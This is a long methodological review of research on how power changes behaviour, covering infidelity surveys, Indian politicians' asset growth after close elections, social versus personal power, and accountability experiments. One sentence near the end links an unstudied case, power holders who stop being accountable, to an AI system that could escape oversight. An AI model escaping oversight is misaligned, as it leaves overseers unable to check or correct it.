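Surveys can ask about behaviour that no ethics committee would let an experimenter provoke. In *Power increases infidelity among men and women* (2011), Lammers, Stoker and colleagues analysed answers from 1,561 professionals. The respondents were readers of a weekly magazine for professionals, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Power, Confidence and…Infidelity*, and they filled in the survey anonymously online. (Diederik Stapel is a co-author of this paper too, but Tilburg University's record marks it as not fraudulent.)

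More powerful respondents were more likely to have been unfaithful and to expect to be unfaithful in future, and the relationship was the same for women and men. NPR reported that the most powerful were 30% more likely to have affairs than the least powerful. For example, if 20% of the least powerful had had affairs, 26% of the most powerful would have.

The researchers concluded that power makes people more confident that they can attract partners, and that this confidence leads to affairs. Their data fit this account, but would look much the same if confident people were more likely both to win promotion and to have affairs. Five years later, Lammers and Maner (2016), in *Power and Attraction to the Counternormative Aspects of Infidelity*, listed three further possibilities. Power might free people from social norms, increase their appetite for sex of any kind, or make men more attractive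 to others. The last would give powerful men more opportunities without changing them, though it doesn't explain why the survey found the same pattern among women.

All of these explanations assume that power came before the behaviour. Imagine a firm with 1,000 employees, 200 of whom would falsify their expenses in any job. These 200 also want promotion more than their colleagues do, and 60 of them become managers, along with 80 of the other 800. As a result, 60 of the 140 managers falsify their expenses (43%), compared with 140 of the 860 people below them (16%). A survey would show that managers were more than two and a half times as likely to do this as their staff, even though promotion had not changed anyone's behaviour.

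Managers may differ from other staff because of who gets promoted, not because of what power does to them. Sturm and Antonakis complain that much of the fieldwork on power does not rule out this selection problem. Selection can also hide a real effect. If a firm promoted only its most honest staff, power could corrupt many of them before managers as a group looked less honest than everyone else. Researchers can adjust their results for ambition or honesty, but only as well as they can measure them, and people who cut corners have reason not to admit it in a questionnaire.

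One improvement is to follow the same people as their power changes. Chaudhary and Yuan (2021), in *Private Returns to Bureaucratic Appointments*, did this with the financial disclosures of elite Indian civil servants, who earn fixed salaries. After a transfer to an important ministry, the annual growth rate of their assets was 10% higher by value and 4.4% higher by number. Lifelong greed alone can't explain the change, because it would have been present before the transfer too. But transfers aren't random, and an official who has just decided to get rich may lobby for a lucrative post.

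### Politicians who barely won

Close elections come closer to random assignment. A candidate who wins by 30 points probably differs from her opponent in talent, money or connections. When the margin is a few hundred votes, rain on polling day could have reversed the result, so narrow winners and narrow losers should be similar on average. Any later difference between them is probably due to holding office.

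Fisman, Schulz and Vig (2014), in *The Private Returns to Public Office*, applied this idea to Indian state politicians. Since 2003, candidates have had to declare what they, their spouses and their dependants own and owe. Penalties for false declarations include up to six months in prison. A candidate who runs in two consecutive elections therefore declares her wealth twice, about five years apart. In the version of the study in Schulz's thesis, *Essays in Finance and Economics* (2014), the main sample was 570 contests in 24 states in which both the winner and the runner-up ran again. The median winner and the median runner-up each started with about 3.8 million rupees, or $76,000.

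The researchers compared winners with runners-up in all 570 contests, then only in those with margins below 10, 5 and 3 percentage points. They also used a regression discontinuity design, which relates the growth in candidates' wealth to their margin of defeat or victory and tests for a jump in growth between narrow losers and narrow winners.

| Comparison | Extra growth in net wealth per year |
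|---|---|
| Winners against runners-up, all contests | 3.4% |
| Winners against runners-up, close contests | 3% to 4% |
| Jump at the point of winning | 4.5% |
| Ministers against other winners | More than 12% |
| Ministers against former ministers | 6.4% |

Rikhil Bhavnani estimated the winners' advantage at 4% to 6% in a separate study of Indian elections, according to the Association for Democratic Reforms, the campaign group whose lawsuit helped bring in the disclosures.

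A repeat election in the state of Bihar provided another test. The vote in February 2005 produced a hung assembly, so the state voted again in October. Some candidates won the first vote and lost the second, while others did the opposite, so everyone in this comparison had won once and lost once. Those who ended up in office got richer faster than those who did not, by about as much as winners in Bihar and similar states did in the main analysis.

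The comparisons leave out everyone who ran only once. If runners-up who made a fortune in business lost interest in politics, the remaining runners-up would be poorer than runners-up as a whole, and the comparisons would overstate the advantage of office. Schulz thinks the opposite bias is more likely, because losing candidates who also lost money may be unable to afford another campaign. Corrupt politicians also have good reason to leave bribes off the form, which would make the true advantage larger than the measured one.

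### Opportunity or character

These results are good evidence that holding office makes politicians richer, but much weaker evidence that it makes them greedier. A mining company has no reason to bribe a candidate who lost by 200 votes, even if she would have taken the money.

Some of the gain may be legitimate salary. For a politician who starts with 3.8 million rupees, an extra 3.4% is about 130,000 rupees a year, not much more than the median official salary of 96,000. But salaries can't explain why ministers gained so much more than other winners, because ministers' official pay is only modestly higher. Ministers do control far more public money. Schulz describes one scandal in which more than $200 million disappeared from Bihar's treasury, far more than is at stake in any laboratory game.

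The differences between states also suggest that winners gained because office gave them opportunities to enrich themselves. In four states with a reputation for corruption (Bihar, Madhya Pradesh, Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh), the jump at the point of winning was more than 10% a year, while in the other states there was no jump. This pattern is also consistent with power changing winners' character, since a corrupted politician would still need opportunities to steal, but opportunity alone could explain it.

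The best hint of a change in character comes from comparing politicians by experience. Winners who had not recently held office did no better than runners-up, and possibly worse, whereas incumbents who won had an advantage of more than 12% a year. This is roughly what one would expect if office corrupted people slowly, which a half-hour experiment could not detect. But experienced politicians also have better connections and know more about where to find money, and those who profit most from office may be the most eager to stay in it. Part of the incumbents' advantage also arises because incumbents who lost their seats did badly afterwards.

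As in the payoff games, a second task with the same temptation for everyone would help to separate the explanations. Researchers could, for example, ask narrow winners and narrow losers to roll a die in private and pay them according to the number they report. If the winners exaggerated more, holding office would have changed more than their opportunities. A sudden loss of law enforcement, such as a police strike, is a natural experiment on the effect of opportunity, because it changes what people can get away with before their characters have had much time to change.

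### What else comes with rank

Even if researchers could randomly assign people to be ministers or managers, they could not isolate the effects of power, because people in these jobs also tend to have more money, more admirers, longer working days and more people watching them.

Richer people may behave differently whether or not they control anyone. *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes pooled evidence that people of higher social class are slightly more generous and cooperative, so an executive's generosity may reflect wealth rather than power. Workload can also make people look worse than they are. A manager who forgets a subordinate's name may seem self-absorbed, but she may have 40 names to remember, while each subordinate has to remember only hers.

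Status is harder to separate from power. *Examining the connection between position-based power and social status across 70 cultures* (2025) reports that the two are more closely linked where people think power holders care about others, and in countries such as Malaysia, Senegal and South Korea. Comparing managers with their staff therefore confounds power with status more in some places than in others.

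Hadar, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status*, tried to separate the effects of power and status. Because people often help partly to win admiration, they studied helpful acts that do not raise the helper's status and might lower it. In the first set of studies, with 824 participants, those in high-power roles were more likely than those in high-status roles to prevent harm or give help when doing so would hurt their own reputation. In another study, 150 people divided resources anonymously in a dictator game, and those who felt more powerful gave more, while those who felt they had more status gave less. In a study of 1,135 people, those with higher status on Twitter were slower to speak up for others.

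The role studies are the strongest part of this evidence. The dictator game and the Twitter data compare people who already differed, so they have the same selection problem. The researchers also chose acts that could make people lose respect. People with high status have more respect to lose, so it isn't surprising that they held back. They might well help more than others when helping is visible and popular. This could also explain why Blader and Chen found the opposite pattern for fairness, because treating people fairly usually earns respect.

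Power and status may also interact. *Lacking status hinders prosocial behavior among the powerful* reports two small studies, with 78 and 142 participants, in which low status made people less helpful only if they had high power. If that is right, researchers can't isolate a single effect of power by controlling for status, because the size of the effect depends on the powerful person's status.

Scrutiny also distorts the field evidence. Journalists investigate ministers more closely than clerks, so the public hears about more misconduct by ministers even if both groups misbehave equally often. In a 1997 survey that Schulz cites, Indian voters named ministers as the most corrupt part of government, ahead of the police, but Schulz accepts that the ministers' visibility could explain this.

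Scrutiny also changes who stays in power. Fisman, Schulz and Vig (2019), in *Financial disclosure and political selection*, found that incumbents became 13 percentage points more likely to leave politics once the disclosure rules applied to them. Those who stayed were more likely to win than before, which suggests that voters approved of who had left. A researcher who compared politicians before and after the rules might conclude that scrutiny had made them more honest, when some of the least honest had left politics.

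## Freedom from others' control, and accountability to them

A minister who has to publish her assets controls as much public money as before, but other people have gained some control over her, so she is less free to do what she likes with it. Most experiments on power change a person's control over others and others' control over that person at once, so their results can't show which one caused the effect.

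### Two kinds of power

Social power is control over others, and personal power is freedom from others' control. A person can have one without the other. A manager who sets the pay of forty people has plenty of social power, but she has little personal power if auditors check every decision and her own boss can reverse it. A hermit who grows his own food and takes orders from nobody has personal power, but no social power because he has no one to direct. Sturm and Antonakis count both as parts of interpersonal power. That works for describing a president, who usually has a lot of each, but it doesn't help an experimenter who wants to know which of them changed the president's behaviour.

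Personal power is also narrower than autonomy in the everyday sense. Kim and May (2025), in *A two-factor scale of perceived power*, imagine a son whose parents want him to become a doctor. He refuses, then goes into law, which doesn't interest him. He has resisted his parents' influence, but he isn't living the life he wants.

The usual procedures mix social power with personal power. The Lego managers expected to evaluate the builders, who could not evaluate them. Leaders in the payoff games set their followers' pay and their own, and no follower could object. The recall task mixes the two less obviously, because its high-power group thinks about having social power while its low-power group thinks about lacking personal power. Kim and May make this criticism of Tost and colleagues' experiments on advice, but it applies equally to the original task.

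### Whether control over others brings freedom

To separate control over others from freedom from others' control, researchers need four essay topics: controlling others, having no control over others, being free of others' control, and being under it. In *Does Influence Beget Autonomy?*, Leach, Weick and Lammers gave 298 students seven minutes to write about one of these or about their last trip to buy groceries. The students then rated how much control they had had, in that event, over other people and over what happened to themselves. The researchers pooled these ratings with those of 498 people from earlier studies.

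The table shows how much control over their own outcomes people reported in one kind of event compared with another. A positive number means they reported more control in the event on the left.

| Event | Compared with | Difference in autonomy (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling others | Being under others' control | 1.41 |
| Controlling others | A neutral event | −0.09 |
| Controlling others | Having no control over others | 0.15 |
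| Controlling others | Being free of others' control | −0.70 |
| Having no control over others | Being under others' control | 1.13 |

The usual recall task compares controlling others with being under their control, and the table shows the largest difference between these two conditions. Yet people who recalled controlling others had been no more autonomous in that event than people who recalled a neutral one. If a two-group study finds that "the powerful" are bolder, this may be because the other participants were recalling a time when they had lost their freedom. Schaerer and colleagues' results on speaking first in meetings would fit this explanation, since most of the difference came from subordinates keeping quiet.

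Leach and colleagues expected control over others to bring freedom and were surprised that it apparently did not. A fairly large benefit is still possible, because the confidence interval for having control over others, compared with having none, runs from −0.47 to 0.77. Results also varied considerably between the samples, which came from several countries.

The evidence on low power is clearer. People who recalled being under someone's control had about as little influence over others as people who recalled having no control over anyone (g = 0.18, not significant), but they had much less autonomy. This makes sense because an employee who needs permission for everything can hardly direct anybody else, whereas someone with nobody to direct may still run her own life. However, in the only sample that tested it, people who recalled having no control over others had less autonomy than the grocery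 shoppers (g = −0.43), so lacking social power may also reduce people's freedom somewhat.

Leach and colleagues suggest that managers may not feel freer than anyone else because modern managers are supposed to attend to their subordinates' interests and because appraisal systems expose them to more scrutiny. They also suggest that rank may bring freedom only at the very top, where nobody in the organization evaluates the person in charge. Few studies include anyone in that position.

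Leach and colleagues also surveyed 266 students and found that social and personal power were weakly correlated (r = .21), with the relationship mostly confined to people with little power. This supports the essay results less than it seems to, because the survey measured social power with the Sense of Power Scale, and Kim and May later found that scores on this scale correlated about as strongly with personal power (.27) as with social power (.26).

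### Measuring and changing them separately

Kim and May's own questionnaire measures social power with five items, such as "People take orders from me", and personal power with five others, such as "Others have little to no say regarding what I do". Across 2,430 people, the two scores correlated at only .17, with a range of .01 to .39 across samples. People who feel in charge of others are therefore only slightly more likely to feel free of others' control.

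Kim and May then tested whether an experimenter could change one feeling without the other. They asked 247 online workers to recall one situation in which they had high or low personal power and another in which they had high or low social power. The study used all four combinations and varied the order of the two tasks. Participants then filled in the questionnaire. The table shows the standardized effect of each recall task on each score.

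| Memory | Effect on personal power score | Effect on social power score |
|---|---|---|
| High rather than low personal power | 0.41 | −0.04 |
| High rather than low social power | 0.08 | 0.27 |

Only the two larger effects on the diagonal (0.41 and 0.27) were statistically significant. Each memory seems to have changed only the score it was meant to change, as one would hope from a cleaner version of the recall task. Still, a participant who has just described giving orders may agree more strongly with "People take orders from me" without feeling any different. Nobody in the experiment gained control over a real person or escaped anyone's control.

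The distinction is worth making only if the two kinds of power relate to behaviour differently. In another of Kim and May's studies, 202 people imagined buying photo software. Those with more personal power were more inclined to consult online reviews first (β = .13), and those with more social power were less inclined to (β = −.12). A researcher who added the two scores would probably have missed both relationships. But Kim and May only measured participants' power here, so they can't tell whether it changed anyone's interest in reviews. People who like being in charge, for example, may trust their own judgement whether or not they have power.

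### The stereotyping result and its standing

The best-known claim that social and personal power have different effects comes from *Differentiating Social and Personal Power* (Lammers, Stoker and Stapel, 2009). Earlier studies disagreed about whether power makes people rely more on stereotypes. Lammers and colleagues argued that social power connects people to those they control, while personal power makes them independent of others. In an experiment with 113 people and a large field study, they reported that social power reduced stereotyping and personal power increased it, but that both had similar effects on behavioural approach, the readiness to act that approach-inhibition theory predicts.

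If this is right, it would explain the earlier disagreement. According to Kim and May, studies in which power increased stereotyping had usually made participants feel independent, while studies in which power reduced it had made them feel responsible for others.

Diederik Stapel's involvement means the paper's standing must be checked. The University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012) reports that three investigating committees established fraud in 55 of his publications. Willem Levelt, who chaired one of them, wrote that the committees had examined 137 publications and found serious evidence of fraud in 10 more. Retraction Watch's *No academic post for fraudster Diederik Stapel, after all* reports 58 retractions.

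The 2009 paper does not appear to have been retracted, since the journal's page for it carried no retraction notice in May 2026. In 2011 Joris Lammers stated on his university web page that he had collected the data for all the papers listed there, or personally overseen their collection. Univers' *All research done by Stapel under scrutiny* (2011) compared his list with Stapel's publications and found only one joint paper missing, a different one about power and income. Lammers's statement is reassuring, but he is one of the paper's authors, so an independent replication should count for more.

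*Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* (Mayiwar and Lai, 2019) repeated the experiment with 295 people. Social power again produced less stereotyping than personal power, but the effects were considerably smaller than in the original, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The effects on behavioural approach did not replicate.

Lammers and Stoker replied in *Social and Personal Power* that these results largely support their own. They blame an unreliable measure for the weaker stereotyping result and changes to the instructions for the missing effect on approach. They also argue that the data are consistent with medium-sized effects, which may be true, but data from a noisy measure are usually consistent with small effects too. Without a difference from the control group, we can't say whether social power reduces stereotyping, personal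 power increases it, or both.

In a later experiment, *The effects of social vs. personal power on universal dimensions* (2023), Lai asked 377 people for their impressions of either poor or rich people. Social and personal power again had different effects, and personal power made judgements of warmth more stereotypical. The distinction therefore seems likely to matter for how people judge others, though probably less than the 2009 paper suggested.

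The pooled analysis by Leach and colleagues includes 112 people from the 2009 paper, which had no low-power groups. The 2009 data therefore can't have affected any comparison involving low power, including those behind the pooled analysis's main conclusion that people under others' control also lack influence.

### What people want power for

People want control over others even though it often brings them no extra freedom. Lammers, Stoker, Rink and Galinsky argued in a 2016 paper that the desire for power reflects a need for autonomy. According to Leach and colleagues' summary of this work and an earlier study by Van Dijke and Poppe, people who could increase either their influence or their autonomy were more likely to choose autonomy, and gaining it could also satisfy their general desire for power.

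These findings fit Ferreira and colleagues' results on decision rights better than Pikulina and Tergiman's, in which some people gave up pay just to control what others received. Even if such people are a minority, they may be more likely to end up in charge.

People who seek influence to gain freedom may often be disappointed. Leach and colleagues suggest that when people imagine power, they think more readily of tyrants and overpaid bankers than of power holders burdened with responsibility. Still, the large difference between controlling others and being controlled suggests that someone whose boss controls her now might be right to want a promotion. She would probably regain a normal amount of freedom, but not the freedom she imagines her boss has.

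### Being seen, questioned or punished

Auditors can limit a manager's freedom without giving her orders, because she knows she will have to answer for what she does. *The Dark Side of Leadership*, Rus's 2009 dissertation, uses Lerner and Tetlock's definition of accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs, feelings and actions to others. In ordinary use, the word also covers being observed and being open to punishment, either of which can happen without anyone asking for reasons.

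An experimenter who wants to know how accountability works has to decide which conditions to change: whether others can see what a person does, whether she has to explain it, or whether she can be penalized for it. These conditions can occur separately. Voters may be able to read a councillor's expenses online even if nobody ever asks her about them. A judge has to give written reasons for her rulings, but in many countries it is almost impossible to dismiss her for giving poor ones. A driver caught by a speed camera can lose her licence without anybody asking why she was speeding.

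Accountability is also different from a lack of personal power. A prisoner in a locked cell has almost no personal power, but nobody asks him to justify how he spends his time. A judge must explain her rulings, but she can decide each case as she sees fit.

Participants' behavior depends more on whether they think they can be observed or identified than on whether they actually can be. Galinsky and colleagues filmed what participants did with the fan, but being filmed could not have restrained people who didn't know about the camera. People who merely suspect that someone can identify them may hold back, so Giurge and colleagues excluded leaders whose sessions were too small to guarantee anonymity.

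### Leaders who expected an interview

Rus's experiment varied power and accountability separately. Each of 82 business students believed they were leading three other people over a computer network, but those people did not exist. All the students heard that a test had picked them as leader, so the compliment that came with the role was the same for everyone. High-power leaders could use their evaluations to fire or reprimand subordinates, while low-power leaders could use them only to give feedback.

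The team had to rank 12 items by their usefulness after a plane crash in the desert. The leader assigned four items to each subordinate, wrote emails to motivate them, and then divided 420 points among the four team members. Every point a leader kept was an entry in a lottery for €50 prizes.

Just before this decision, half the leaders read that the experimenter would later interview them in detail about their reasons. They also read that the researchers were interested in how leaders reached their decision, not in the distribution itself. The other leaders did not read any of this.

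| Average points the leader kept | No interview expected | Interview expected |
|---|---|---|
| High power | 149.14 | 121.00 |
| Low power | 124.90 | 123.91 |

An equal share would have been 105 points, and every group of leaders gave themselves somewhat more than they gave their subordinates. High-power leaders who expected no interview kept 44 points more than an equal share. Those who expected an interview kept only 16 more, about the same as low-power leaders. Expecting an interview made a large difference to high-power leaders (d is roughly 0.9), but the estimate is imprecise because each group had only about 20 people.

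This design avoids the main problem with the payoff games. All the leaders divided the same 420 points among the same number of people, so neither a longer menu nor a smaller loss per follower can explain why high-power leaders took more. They may have become greedier, or they may have thought that a leader who can fire people has a bigger job and deserves better pay. The second explanation doesn't require any loss of conscience, but it suggests that some leaders did not want to defend that argument in an interview.

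Rus predicted that the interview would matter less to low-power leaders because people with little power already feel accountable. The manipulation check doesn't support this explanation. Leaders' ratings of how accountable they felt depended on whether they expected an interview, but not significantly on how much power they had. A simpler explanation is that low-power leaders were taking little more than they could comfortably justify, so the interview gave them no reason to take less.

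The experiment varied whether leaders had to justify themselves. The computer recorded everyone's choices for the researchers to see, and nobody faced a penalty. However, an interview meant facing someone who presumably knew how many points the leader had kept, so it may also have made leaders feel more exposed.

The instructions also told accountable leaders to keep in mind why they were dividing the points as they did, but gave the other leaders no such reminder. Thinking about their reasons might have been enough to make the accountable leaders fairer. To test this, an experimenter could ask a third group to write down their reasons and then throw the paper away unread.

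Rus, van Knippenberg and van Knippenberg (2012), in *Leader power and self-serving behavior*, report the same pattern across three studies, using both experiments and measured differences between leaders. Accountability is harder to interpret when researchers measure it. Rus surveyed 166 British managers using a four-item scale that included whether they often had to explain their actions and whether colleagues closely scrutinized their work. A manager could get the same score by being watched constantly or by having to explain her actions often.

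### Answering for methods or results

Rus's leaders expected questions about how they had reached their decision. Many powerful people answer mainly for outcomes. In *Masters of the universe*, Pitesa and Thau tested whether this difference matters in situations of moral hazard, where one person takes a risk and others bear much of the cost if it goes badly. A typical case is a fund manager who earns a bonus when a bet pays off, but whose clients lose their savings when it doesn't.

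*Masters of the universe* (Pitesa and Thau, 2013) reports three studies on investing other people's money, which used different decision tasks, samples and ways of varying power and accountability. Power made people more likely to decide in their own interest, and the effect depended on how they had to answer for their decisions. The journalist David Berreby draws the practical lesson that powerful people are restrained by having to answer for their procedure, but not by having to answer for their results.

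Accountability for results may not discourage recklessness. Suppose a manager makes a reckless investment that has a 70% chance of making money. If her superiors look only at returns, she will seem competent seven times out of ten and can blame the market when it loses money. If they ask how she chose the investment, she has to defend the risk even when it pays off.

Pitesa and Thau changed what people would have to justify, whereas Rus changed whether they would have to justify anything. Neither finding is about the threat of punishment, though a fund manager may well care more about losing her job than about an awkward conversation with her superiors, whatever they ask her to justify.

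### The boss who still has a boss

A student who becomes a boss in a laboratory experiment gains control over her subordinates, but the experimenter still records her choices, pays her and can end the session. She is more like a middle manager than a dictator. In Kipnis's experiment, for example, supervisors with and without the power to fire people all answered to the same researcher. Comparing the two groups is fair, but it shows only how additional control affects people who remain under someone else's authority.

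This could make power look less harmful than it is. In Rus's experiment, additional power led people to take more only when they expected no interview. Even leaders who expected no interview felt somewhat accountable, rating their accountability at 3.89 on a seven-point scale. If taking part in an experiment restrains people in a similar way to the interview, they would take more with no experimenter around.

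The experimenter's authority may also make people behave worse, because people who answer to an experimenter can treat the experimenter as responsible for what they do. The Stanford guards could do this, as could the leaders in the payoff games, to a lesser degree.

The table compares what experimenters varied with what they held constant.

| Experiment | Control over others | Freedom or accountability |
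|---|---|---|
| Kipnis | Varied: pay, transfers and firing | Constant |
| Bendahan and colleagues | Varied: number of followers and options | Constant: no interview or penalty |
| Kim and May | Varied in memory only | Personal power varied in memory only |
| Rus | Varied: firing and reprimands | Varied: an interview about reasons |
| Pitesa and Thau | Varied | Varied: the manner of answering for a decision |

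None of these experiments varied both real control over others and the chance of punishment. Bendahan and colleagues' proposal to give leaders a known risk of getting caught would partly fill this gap, especially if only some leaders also had to explain themselves. The Indian disclosure rules show why a controlled experiment would help. The rules simultaneously let voters see politicians' declared wealth and made false declarations punishable, so their effects can't be credited to either change alone.

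Rus's leaders also answered to the experimenter, not to the people they could fire. Accountability to subordinates, like a mayor's to the voters she governs, would be harder to test. Subordinates who can punish their boss have some control over her, which makes her control over them less asymmetric, so the experimenter would be reducing her power as well as making her accountable.

Another missing case is someone who already has power and then stops being accountable. This case is also the most relevant to an AI system that could escape oversight. Rus could have told all the high-power leaders to expect an interview, let them divide one set of points, and then cancelled the interview for half of them before a second division. If those leaders then kept more than leaders who had never expected an interview, the earlier supervision would have held them back for a while and then left them greedier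 once it ended.

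## Whether the procedures capture the same thing

Reviews of power research often cite an essay experiment, a manager role-play and a survey of executives together. That makes sense only if the three procedures change or measure the same thing. We can check whether they make people feel equally powerful, change behaviour in the same way, and do so through the same mechanism. Two procedures could match on feelings and behaviour but differ in mechanism. For example, one participant may take a gamble because she feels optimistic, and another because he has guessed that the researcher hopes he will.

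Few researchers have run two procedures side by side in one experiment. Khademi and colleagues did, comparing the recall task with their lottery-ticket design.

### Felt power after an essay or an allocation

In the first pretest, 292 online workers either wrote an essay or joined a group of seven. The essays were about having power, being under someone's power, or the writer's last trip to the grocery store. In each group, an allocator divided five lottery tickets among five receivers while an observer watched. Each ticket had a one-in-ten chance of winning a dollar, so the allocator controlled tickets worth about 50 cents in total. Everyone then rated how powerful they felt.

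| Average felt power (1 to 7) | Recall | Allocation |
|---|---|---|
| High power (essay writer or allocator) | 5.16 | 5.38 |
| Neutral (grocery essay or observer) | 3.94 | 2.71 |
| Low power (essay writer or receiver) | 2.56 | 2.88 |

The two high-power groups felt about equally powerful. This gives some support for treating the procedures as equivalent, but it is also a little surprising, because controlling 50 cents gives a person little power. People may rate their power by comparing themselves with others in the situation, and an allocator is the most powerful member of her group of seven. If so, two people can give the same rating while holding very different amounts of power.

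The two neutral groups differed in felt power, although neither had anything to gain or lose from the allocator's decision. Observers felt much less powerful than people who wrote about groceries, and about as powerless as receivers, whose winnings depended on the allocator. Felt power therefore did not match who depended on whom. Khademi and colleagues suggest that observers may have felt left out or disliked a division they couldn't change.

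The researchers wanted both procedures to shift felt power by similar amounts in the main experiment, so they compared high-power with low-power essay writers, but allocators with observers rather than receivers. In a second pretest with 606 people, felt power differed by 2.11 points between the recall groups (d = 1.29) and by 2.68 points between the allocation groups (d = 1.73). Observers also earned the same as allocators, whereas receivers could win extra money. But the recall groups remember either having power or being under it, while the allocation groups either have power or watch someone else use it. This mismatch could create a difference in results between the procedures or hide a real one.

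### Guessing the hypothesis

About 1,630 people took part in the main experiment. Half of those in each procedure rated how powerful they felt, and then everyone completed three measures of risk-taking. They pumped up ten balloons on a screen, where each pump earned a point but could burst the balloon and lose that round's points. They rated their general willingness to take risks from 1 to 7. Finally, they made a series of choices between a guaranteed sum and a 50% chance of $7. Only the balloons and the lottery choices could earn them real money.

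Afterwards the researchers asked participants what the study was about, first with an open question and then with a list of 18 possible relationships, and paid them 10 cents for picking the right one.

| Procedure | Guessed the hypothesis from the list | Guessed it in the open question |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation, no manipulation check | 7% | 0.5% |
| Allocation with a check | 32% | 5% |
| Recall, no check | 33% | 10% |
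| Recall with a check | 46% | 12% |

The researchers treat the open question as a lower bound on how many people guessed the hypothesis, because some may not write down what they suspect. They treat the list as an upper bound, because it may suggest a hypothesis that people had not considered during the study. On both measures, people were far more likely to guess the hypothesis after the essay than after the allocation, which supports Sturm and Antonakis's suspicions about recall. On the list measure, they were as likely to guess it after a single question about felt power as after the whole essay. Experience with such studies explains only a little of this. A quarter of the people in the recall groups had done a similar task before, and 47% of them guessed correctly, compared with 37% of the newcomers.

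### Taking the gamble

Participants who correctly guess the hypothesis distort the results only if they act on their guess. Across all the conditions, power raised people's ratings of their own willingness to take risks by 0.17 points, or about a tenth of a standard deviation (p = .04). It had no detectable effect on the balloon task (p = .65) or the lottery (p = .87). This looks like a demand effect, because the effect was detected only in the self-ratings, where people's answers had no consequences.

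If demand were the whole explanation, though, the effect on self-ratings should be largest where most people guessed. It was 0.05 points for allocation without a check, 0.25 for recall without one, and about the same for the two procedures with a check (0.20 for allocation, 0.18 for recall). None of these effects differed significantly from any other, but that doesn't show that recalling and allocating are equivalent. The data are compatible with a difference between the two procedures without a check of anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.64 points. Neither procedure changed paid risk-taking, and that shared null result isn't evidence that they capture the same thing either.

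Khademi and colleagues also tested whether power had a larger effect when more people guessed the hypothesis. Guessers may differ from other people in many ways, so the researchers used only the variation in guessing that came from randomly assigning people to procedures and checks. They found no reliable sign of a larger effect. However, this method assumes that recall and allocation differ in their effects on risk-taking only because one makes the hypothesis easier to guess. That assumption fails if remembering a subordinate and controlling someone's lottery tickets are different kinds of experience. The analysis therefore can't show whether the procedures capture the same thing, because it assumes they do, apart from differences in guessing.

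The three risk tasks are also limited for this purpose because the allocators gambled only with their own money, after they had decided what the receivers got. If real control mainly changes how people treat those who depend on them, these tasks would not show it.

### Feeling responsible for someone

In *The prosocial side of power*, Tost and Johnson (2019) argue that power over subordinates makes people feel responsible for them, because organizations have norms about using power kindly and because the person in charge can see that others depend on her. They argue that she then identifies with her subordinates and puts their interests ahead of her own. They tested this in three preregistered experiments and a survey.

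Their third experiment included both structural and recalled power. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) lists the effects on this kind of self-sacrifice as g = 0.40 for structural power (95% interval 0.06 to 0.73) and g = 0.06 for recalled power (−0.28 to 0.39), with 71 people in each group.

The theory gives a reason to expect this pattern. A participant who remembers a former employee may recall feeling responsible for him, but he no longer depends on her. However, the fact that one effect was significant and the other was not doesn't make them significantly different from each other. Judging by their intervals, the gap of 0.34 could easily be due to chance. The result justifies a larger experiment, with perhaps several hundred people in each group.

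### Pooling the experiments on helping

Zhu and colleagues combined 106 effects from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people and behaviour such as helping, donating, cooperating and forgiving. On average, power made almost no difference to this behaviour (g = −0.08, interval −0.26 to 0.11). They then compared the procedures.

| Procedure | Number of effects | Average effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
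| Structural, such as assigned ranks | 29 | −0.10 | −0.35 to 0.15 |
| Recalled or imagined power | 66 | −0.03 | −0.23 to 0.17 |
| Words or images about power | 9 | −0.22 | −0.63 to 0.19 |

These averages did not differ significantly (p = .49). Zhu and colleagues suggest that it may not matter how researchers induce a sense of power as long as they succeed, though they say this needs further testing. They cite experiments by Jin, Zhu and Tu as evidence that both role-play and recall made people more generous, but their own table lists only small, nonsignificant effects for those experiments.

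The averages also describe few of the individual experiments well. The structural effects in the table range from −2.00 to 1.89, and those for recalled or imagined power from −1.14 to 1.67. With so much variation within each category, procedures that work quite differently could easily produce similar averages.

The structural group also combines hierarchical role-plays with games whose rules give one player an advantage, so the comparison doesn't isolate real control over money. Khademi and colleagues count role-play as priming instead. Moving it from the structural group to the priming group might change whether the two groups differ.

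### Whether anyone is watching

The setting seemed to matter much more than the procedure. Power made participants considerably more helpful when other people could see the behaviour (g = 0.75) and seemed to make them less helpful when nobody could (g = −0.37), although the second effect narrowly missed significance (p = .06). Power also increased helping when an appeal stressed what the helper would gain (g = 0.72), but not when it stressed the benefit to others (g = −0.07). Zhu and colleagues propose that both results occur because power makes people think more about themselves, including their reputations.

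If that is right, the same procedure can make people more or less generous depending on who is watching. Researchers who compared a public role-play study with an anonymous essay study might wrongly conclude that roles and essays have opposite effects.

The figures need some care because the study table contains errors. In more than 20 of the 106 rows, the sign of the effect is inconsistent with its interval. One cooperation experiment, for example, has an effect of −0.50 with an interval from 0.10 to 0.89. Five of these rows are among the 13 for behaviour that nobody could see. If these five effects were actually positive, the simple average of the 13 would change from −0.41 to 0.14.

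The effects are probably right and the intervals wrong. One of the five rows comes from experiments by Yao and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues also describe those results in words, reporting that powerful participants donated less than powerless ones when donors' names stayed private, which matches the negative effect in the table. Perhaps somebody calculated every effect as a positive number and later corrected the signs of the effects but not of the intervals. Anyone reusing the table should still check it against the original papers.

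Four of the ten effects for visible behaviour appear to come from two experiments that the researchers counted twice, once from a thesis by Yang and once from the published article. The two sources share a title, sample sizes and percentages of women. Without these four, six effects from two papers remain, with a simple average of 0.62. Several of the experiments in those papers also appealed to the helper's self-interest, so it is hard to separate the effect of being seen from that of having something to gain.

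The best support comes from comparisons within single experiments. Yao and colleagues found that powerful participants gave more than powerless ones when donors' names were public and less when the names were private. The procedure for inducing power was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the reversal. Being observed seems to have mattered to the donors because it gave them a chance to look good, whereas Rus's leaders, who took less when they expected to explain themselves, risked looking bad.

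### Having rank and feeling powerful

The pooled experiments do not show whether power at work resembles power in the laboratory. Wei and Jiao (2025), in *Power Approach-Inhibition Behavior Theory*, combined 261 results from 154 papers, including both experiments and surveys. They separated objective power, such as rank or a chief executive's control of a company, from subjective power, which included questionnaires about felt power, recall tasks, word searches and role-plays.

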